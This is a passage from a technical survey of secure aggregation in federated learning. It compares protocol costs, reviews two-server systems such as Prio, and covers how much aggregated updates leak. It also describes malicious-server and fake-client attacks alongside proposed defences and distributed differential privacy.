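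| Design | What the servers check | Upload per client | Upload time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScionFL | Approximate length and direction | 0.13 MB | 0.1 s |
| Plain sum, 32-bit entries | Nothing | 4 MB | 3 s |
| PINE | Length | Under 10 MB | Under 8 s |
| SeaFlame | Length and size of entries | 50 MB | 40 s |
| ELSA | Length and size of entries | 520 MB | 7 min |
| AlphaFL | Length and size of entries, final total | 770 MB | 10 min |

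A phone on a home connection could easily manage the first three designs. SecAgg's upload is about the same size as the plain sum's, so for unscreened sums the choice depends mainly on whether a second independent operator is available. Server traffic becomes the limit when many phones take part. With a million weights and 6,500 phones per round, the number that trained Gboard's Japanese model, each ELSA server would send about 1 TB per round and each SeaFlame server about 170 GB. PINE's servers exchange almost nothing, but its clients and servers do more arithmetic. Tang and colleagues count about ten times as many additions for PINE as for SeaFlame, and nearly three times as many multiplications.

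If ten hospitals trained an image classifier with 25 million weights using ELSA, each would upload about 13 GB per round, which takes under two minutes at 1 gigabit per second. Each server would then send about 40 GB, which would take about five more minutes. A hundred rounds would take about 12 hours plus computation time, which seems acceptable for a model trained once a month. With SeaFlame, the transfers would take about a minute per round. If the hospitals can find three independent operators, replicated sharing would also make more elaborate checks such as FLTrust practical.

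Hospitals also have more computing power than phones. *FuSeFL* (Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini, 2025) uses that power to hide the shared model too. Pairs of clients train on secret-shared data and a secret-shared model, then send the servers only shares of the update. The protocol assumes one server is fully trusted, because that server pairs the clients and passes messages between them anonymously.

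For a model with 7 billion weights, even a plain 32-bit share takes 28 GB per client per round. One-bit quantisation reduces this to 0.9 GB. The screening protocols are impractical at this size, with uploads of about 350 GB for SeaFlame and 3.6 TB for ELSA. Servers also need a lot of memory, because each must keep every client's share until the set of included updates is final. For 100 clients, 32-bit shares would take up 2.8 TB.

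Clients can avoid most of this by training only a small part of the model, as LoRA does, because d in the cost model is the number of weights the clients send, not the size of the whole model. An adapter with 10 million weights needs 40 MB for a plain share and 500 MB with SeaFlame.

### Two-server systems already in use

The best-known two-server design in practice is Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh introduced in 2017 for collecting statistics. Each client splits its value into shares, one for each server, and attaches a proof, split the same way, that the value is valid. For a yes-or-no question, the proof shows that the hidden number is 0 or 1. The servers check the proof by exchanging a few numbers and learn only that the value is valid. A dishonest client can therefore lie about its answer but can't submit a number like 1,000 to be counted many times.

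Rathee and colleagues list Firefox's usage statistics and COVID-19 exposure notification analytics among the deployments that split trust between servers. The Internet Security Research Group, the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, announced a Prio service in 2020. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, set up a working group on this kind of private measurement in 2022.

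These systems collect short statistics rather than model updates, and Prio becomes slow for long lists of numbers. With 200 clients and 500,000 entries each, Prio's servers took 458 seconds and exchanged about 10 KB each, while ELSA's took 31 seconds but sent 12.8 GB each. Prio+, a successor to Prio, replaces the proofs with Boolean shares of limited length, which makes the servers faster but protects privacy only if they are semi-honest. PINE, another successor, keeps the proofs but makes them much shorter. They add about 22% to the upload for 10,000 weights, and the percentage would be smaller for larger models because proof length grows with the square root of the number of weights.

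## What secure computation leaves exposed

MPC guarantees that the servers learn nothing beyond the output the parties agreed on. In secure aggregation that output is the exact sum of the updates, which the server can analyse like any other data. If a language model has a separate weight for each word, and only one phone in a round has typed a rare surname, every other phone contributes zero to that weight and the total is that phone's own value. The masks hide which phone it was, but the server learns that someone in the group typed the name. Bonawitz and colleagues accepted this limit when they designed SecAgg, and promised only that the server would not learn which users had typed a word.

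### How much one sum reveals

*Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) tests an assumption made in many papers, that the other clients' updates hide each client's contribution much as deliberate noise would. In the test, the server knows two possible updates from one client and has to work out which one the client sent from the sum of all the clients' updates. It first simulates training on similar data to estimate what the other clients' updates usually add up to. Suppose the sum is 14, the candidates are 5 and 11, and the other clients' updates usually total between 7 and 11. The server picks 5, because that leaves a typical total of 9 for the other clients, whereas 11 would leave only 3.

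In the experiments, 60 to 90 of 100 clients took part in the first round of training. For a model of 210 weights trained on census records, the server could reduce its rates of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a candidate to 0.5% simultaneously. Its error rates were lower still for a digit classifier with 7,850 weights, and adding clients improved protection only marginally.

The reason is the ratio of weights to clients. If a model has d weights and the sum covers n other clients, two extreme updates can lie at least

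2√(d/n)

standard deviations apart, measured against the spread of the other clients' total. For the digit classifier and 89 other clients, that is about 19. Each weight gives the server only a faint hint, but the hints add up over thousands of weights. Sending the model in smaller pieces does not help, because the leaks from the pieces add up too.

The test favours the attacker because the researchers picked the most distinguishable pair from 1,000 or 5,000 simulated updates, and a real server would rarely have two exact candidates to choose between. The result rules out a strong guarantee that covers every client, but it does not mean that a server can reconstruct a typical client's data from the sum.

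Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, reached a more reassuring result by measuring average leakage. They bound the mutual information between a client's update and the sum, which is the average amount of information that one reveals about the other. For N clients that each send one gradient from a batch of B examples, the limit for one round is

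C d* / ((N − 1) B) + (d*/2) log(N / (N − 1))

where d* is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary and C depends on their distribution. Both terms fall roughly in proportion to 1/N. The proof assumes that all clients have similar data, and the models of training behind it exclude networks with ReLU, so the team also estimated the leakage experimentally. With more than 20 clients and batches of 32 images, the sum revealed less than 5% of the information in a CIFAR-10 batch.

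Even a small percentage can amount to a whole image. Elkordy and colleagues estimate that a CIFAR-10 image contains 1,403 bits of information, so a leak of 5% of a batch is about 2,200 bits, or more than one image. With federated averaging, the leak fell below 0.1% of a client's 1,000 images, which is again about one image. The leaked bits might be spread thinly over all the images or concentrated on an unusual one, and an average cannot distinguish the two cases. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) also objects that average leakage gives no guarantee for the worst case. The server in Ngo and colleagues' work needs only one bit to choose between two candidates, so their result is compatible with that of Elkordy and colleagues.

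Elkordy and colleagues found that leakage grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Larger batches reduce it, from about 12% of a 16-image CIFAR-10 batch to under 1% of a 256-image batch. Clients that drop out or collude with the server do not count towards N, because the server can subtract their contributions.

The finished model can also reveal whose data went into it. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes a test for medical studies in which several institutions jointly extract common patterns from donors' immune cells. The attacker checks how closely the published patterns reproduce one person's measurements. The patterns tend to fit people in the study better than outsiders, and secure aggregation does not limit this difference because it hides only the intermediate messages.

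*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes pharmaceutical companies that train a shared model with secure aggregation. One company could discover that another had trained on a particular example, but it could not tell which company, as long as every company took part in every round. The partners accept the remaining risk and rely on legal controls to manage it.

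### Subtracting one round from another

If a company skips a round, the server can estimate its update by comparing the totals with and without it. The server can estimate an update even if it never sees two groups that differ by only one client. Güler and colleagues (2021), in *Securing Secure Aggregation*, give an example with three rounds and a different pair of clients in each. If clients 1, 2 and 3 hold the values 5, 7 and 2, clients 1 and 2 produce a total of 12, clients 2 and 3 produce 9, and clients 1 and 3 produce 7. These totals add up to 28 and count every client twice, so the three clients together hold 14. Subtracting 9, the total for clients 2 and 3, leaves client 1's value, 5.

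The calculation is exact only if the clients send the same updates each round. Real updates vary, but only slightly once the model has nearly finished training, and a malicious server can keep them similar by sending out the same weights each time. So and colleagues prove that if updates stay constant, random selection almost certainly exposes every client's update after about as many rounds as there are clients. The proof assumes that the server selects a substantial share of the clients each round, but not almost all of them.

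Multi-RoundSecAgg limits what the server can learn across rounds by putting clients into fixed batches whose members always take part together. If clients 1 and 2 are in one batch and their updates are 5 and 7, the server can learn at most the sum, 12, however it combines the totals from different rounds. Larger batches give more protection but leave the server fewer groups to choose from, so on average fewer clients take part in each round and training slows down. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method reached almost the same accuracy as random client selection.

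Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Disaggregation*, considered an attacker who can read the stored totals but does not know who took part in which round. The attacker uses a log of how often each phone trained, which operators collect to check that training does not drain batteries. If a phone trained three times between rounds 1 and 5, for example, only some attendance records are possible. The attacker searches for records that match both the log and the totals, then solves for each phone's average update. The attack worked for groups of up to thousands of clients, even when their updates varied, but it requires the server to keep the model fixed. An operator running SecAgg has an easier task, because the server already knows whose updates arrived in each round.

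An attacker may not need to recover complete updates. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) reports that membership inference is more accurate when the attacker separates only the update features that the attack uses.

These attacks work only if the same clients take part in several rounds and the group changes between rounds. A phone in a very large system will probably take part only once, and a fixed group of hospitals always produces totals for the same members. The most exposed systems are in between, with perhaps a few hundred clients that join some rounds and miss others.

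### Servers that send different models

Secure aggregation protects the updates that clients compute, but the server chooses the model they compute them from. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a malicious server can use this control to isolate one client's update without breaking the cryptography.

One simple attack exploits ReLU. The server can choose weights that make every input to a ReLU layer negative, so the layer outputs only zeros whatever data the client has. Small changes to those weights then have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero. If the server sends this broken model to clients 2 and 3 and the proper one to client 1, the total equals client 1's gradient. The attack works in a single round with any number of clients. Client 1, whose data is at risk, would see nothing unusual,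 but clients 2 and 3 could notice their zero gradients and refuse to continue, which would leave the server unable to unmask the total.

A second version of the attack is much harder to notice. The server trains part of the model so that two of its weights receive a non-zero gradient only if a particular image is in the client's batch. It sends this model to the target, and sends everyone else a model in which those two weights always have a gradient of zero. The server can then tell from the total for the two weights whether the image is in the target's batch. Pasquini and colleagues tested this on ResNet20, a small image classifier, using three sets of photographs. The attack was about 99% accurate for batches of up to 128 images, and its only errors were false alarms, usually caused by similar pictures. Honest training also produces many zero gradients, so clients cannot easily detect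 the two extra ones.

*LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to recover images from many clients at once. It inserts a convolutional layer and a fully connected layer into the model. Client 1's copy passes its images only to the first block of the fully connected layer's inputs, client 2's copy only to the second block, and so on. A weight whose input is zero has a gradient of zero, so each block of weight gradients in the summed update comes from a single client. The server can then divide gradients to recover the images, as in other analytic attacks.

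With 100 clients holding 64 images each, the LOKI attack recovered 5,290 of the 6,400 CIFAR-100 images from one round of federated averaging. Earlier attacks recovered less than 1% in the same setting. LOKI also lets the server identify which client each image came from. However, it changes the model's architecture, which clients might notice. Gong and colleagues, whose own attack, ARES, changes only a model's weights and biases, add that LOKI requires non-negative inputs, but normalised images usually contain negative values, which ReLU discards.

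Pasquini and colleagues propose two checks that would stop these attacks by ensuring that everyone has the same model:

- **Signed comparison.** Each client signs a short fingerprint of the model it received and sends it to the others through the server. If the fingerprints differ, the clients stop. This adds an interaction, although the clients can sometimes combine it with the protocol's setup.
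- **Masks tied to the model.** Each pair of clients derives its mask from both the shared seed and the model. If clients 1 and 2 have the same model, one adds 11 and the other subtracts 11. If their models differ, one might add 11 while the other subtracts 26, and the server gets a meaningless total. This needs no extra interaction.

Both checks require clients to have each other's genuine public keys, and neither suits asynchronous systems, which deliberately combine updates computed from different versions of the model. The checks also don't stop a server from sending the same altered model to everyone. Zhao and colleagues note that Robbing the Fed can recover many images from a sum of single-step gradients if its inserted layer is large enough. The server would then get the images without any link to individual clients.

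### Fake clients and colluding servers

The attacks above leave real clients in the sum, but a malicious server could instead invent every client except one. Gilbert (2022), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, a thesis from National Taiwan University, argues that secure aggregation therefore cannot protect clients from a malicious server without a trusted third party. The server tells each client who else is taking part and relays all the messages between them, so it can play every other client itself. It can then subtract its own contribution from the total to find the real client's input: if the server contributes 9 and the total is 14, the client must hold 5. Better cryptography cannot prevent this, because the server needs only the correct total.

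The argument is sound, but it does not contradict SecAgg's security proof, which already requires a trusted key directory or an honest key exchange. More importantly, Gilbert points out that a directory may not be enough. The server could register thousands of fake clients and select mostly those, or falsely report that real clients have dropped out until its own clients have a majority. Each key in the directory must therefore belong to a separate, real participant. Ten hospitals can ensure this by exchanging keys when they sign their contract. For phones, someone has to vouch for millions of devices, and the company best placed to do so may also run the server.

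Gilbert also rejects this solution, because the server's operator could bribe or impersonate the third party. By that standard, ordinary encrypted web connections would be insecure too, since browsers rely on outside authorities to confirm a site's identity. A third party does not remove the need for trust, but the operator would have to corrupt another organisation instead of only changing its own software.

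With two non-colluding servers, clients do not have to exchange keys with each other and only need to recognise the two organisations that run the servers. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* relies on the servers not colluding with each other and on a public-key infrastructure. If one server colludes with some of the clients, the other clients' updates remain private. The scheme also hides the sum from both servers. One server masks the sum with random numbers that only it and the clients can generate, and the other passes the masked sum to the clients. A client that shares its key with the second server would let that server unmask the sum.

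Using two servers does not solve the problem of fake clients. A dishonest server could register 99 invented clients alongside a single real one, and the honest server would receive 100 valid submissions. ELSA's rule that a total must include enough clients does not prevent this, because the honest server cannot tell which clients are real.

*Multi-Server Secure Aggregation with Arbitrary Collusion and Heterogeneous Security Constraints* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems with three or more servers, each connected to its own group of clients. Its schemes can protect chosen clients from a server that colludes with many others, however much computing power that server has. The server learns only the sum and what its colluders already know. But the schemes still need a trusted outside key server to generate all the keys beforehand and give them to the clients.

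### Splitting the noise among clients

Differential privacy can limit what the sum reveals. If the server adds the noise, however, it sees the exact sum first, and a malicious server can leave the noise out. Clients can instead each add enough noise to protect their own message, but this makes the model less accurate. Secure aggregation allows a third option, distributed differential privacy, in which the clients each add part of the noise.

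Let z be the standard deviation of the noise that one client would need to protect its update alone. If N clients each add that much, the noise has a standard deviation of z√N in their sum, because independent noise partly cancels, and z/√N in their average. Under secure aggregation the server sees only the sum, so only the sum needs noise of standard deviation z. Each client can then add 1/N of the variance, or a standard deviation of z/√N, and the noise in the average falls to z/N. The table uses z = 1.

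| Clients | Noise in the average if each client protects itself | Noise each client adds under secure aggregation | Resulting noise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 6,500 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.00015 |

With 100 clients, the noise in the average is ten times smaller for the same privacy guarantee, and with 6,500, it is about 80 times smaller.

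Gilbert proposes replacing secure aggregation with noise. Each client would add a random number between −α and α to every weight, and the noise would mostly cancel in the average. But the server would see each message separately, so each client's noise would have to protect that client's message by itself. Noise with a fixed range also gives no privacy guarantee, because the server can rule out a candidate update with certainty if any entry of the message is more than α away from what that update would give. Gilbert's evidence is that known reconstruction attacks, including DLG on LeNet, fail against the noise, but the failure of known attacks is weak support for any defence.

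#### Why the noise has to be discrete

Secure aggregation adds integers, so the clients need noise that takes only integer values. They could add ordinary Gaussian noise and round the result, but this complicates the privacy proof. Rounding a sum that already contains enough noise cannot weaken its guarantee, but here each client would round its own message, which contains only a small part of the noise, before the server adds the messages. The proof therefore has to cover the sum of the rounded values directly.

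A common solution is the discrete Gaussian distribution, which gives each integer k a probability proportional to

exp(−k² / (2s²))

where s sets the width. With s = 1, a client draws 0 about 40% of the time, 1 or −1 about 24% of the time each, and 2 or −2 about 5% each. Suppose the clients that hold 5, 7 and 2 draw 1, −2 and 0. They mask the values 6, 5 and 2 as usual, and the server gets 13 instead of 14. In a real system, the clients first scale up their updates so that a step of one integer is small compared with the noise.

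The modulus must be large enough to hold the sum plus the noise. If the total wraps around, the decoded value will be wrong by a large amount. Privacy is unaffected, because the server could have applied the same modular reduction to a result that was already private.

In 2021, Kairouz, Liu and Steinke proved privacy guarantees for sums of discrete Gaussian noise, which are very close to discrete Gaussian but not exactly so. In their experiments, fewer than 16 bits per value were enough to match the accuracy of models for which a trusted server added the noise. Google's text-selection models did so with 12 bits. Accuracy should be higher than when each client adds enough noise to protect its own update separately, because the noise in the average is smaller by a factor of √N.

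#### Dropouts and dishonest clients

When a client drops out, its noise is missing from the total. If 100 clients each add 1/100 of the required variance and 20 drop out, the total has only 80% of the planned variance, and its standard deviation is 11% too small. The real ε is then larger than the one the operator calculated. To prevent this, each client can add 1/80 of the variance instead. If nobody drops out, the standard deviation is then 12% larger than necessary, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

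Clients can also make the extra noise removable. Each client could generate its extra noise from separate random seeds and split those seeds among the other clients with Shamir's scheme. Once the server has counted the dropouts, the remaining clients would reveal just enough seeds for it to subtract the excess.

Clients that collude with the server cause the same problem as dropouts, because the server can subtract the noise they report. If half of the clients collude, the remaining noise has about 71% of the planned standard deviation. If 99 out of 100 are fake, only the real client's noise is left. When the planned standard deviation z equals the clipping bound, the full noise gives an ε of about 4 for one round at a δ of 0.00001, but the one real client's share gives about 90. Distributed noise therefore needs a reliable way to identify clients as much as the masks do.

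Noise added by the clients protects better against a server that sends different models to different clients. If clients 2 and 3 receive a broken model, their gradients are zero, but they still add their noise, so the server sees client 1's update plus the full amount of noise. Pasquini and colleagues point out that the server can still attribute whatever it learns to client 1. With a small client-level ε, it can learn little about that client whatever the others send, but attribution matters more when ε is large.

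Two servers can add the noise instead of the clients, as in FLiPD, so the amount of noise doesn't fall when clients drop out. Because each server adds the full amount, the total has twice the necessary variance and a standard deviation about 41% too large, regardless of the number of clients.

#### Who operates these systems

Google's use of distributed differential privacy is the best documented. It has applied it to its text-selection models, but with an ε far too large to rule out the attacks described here. Before Google moved Gboard training to trusted hardware, it trained two Gboard language models with both secure aggregation and differential privacy, but the server added the noise after aggregation and so had access to the exact sum. The drug companies use secure aggregation without noise, partly to avoid losing model quality.
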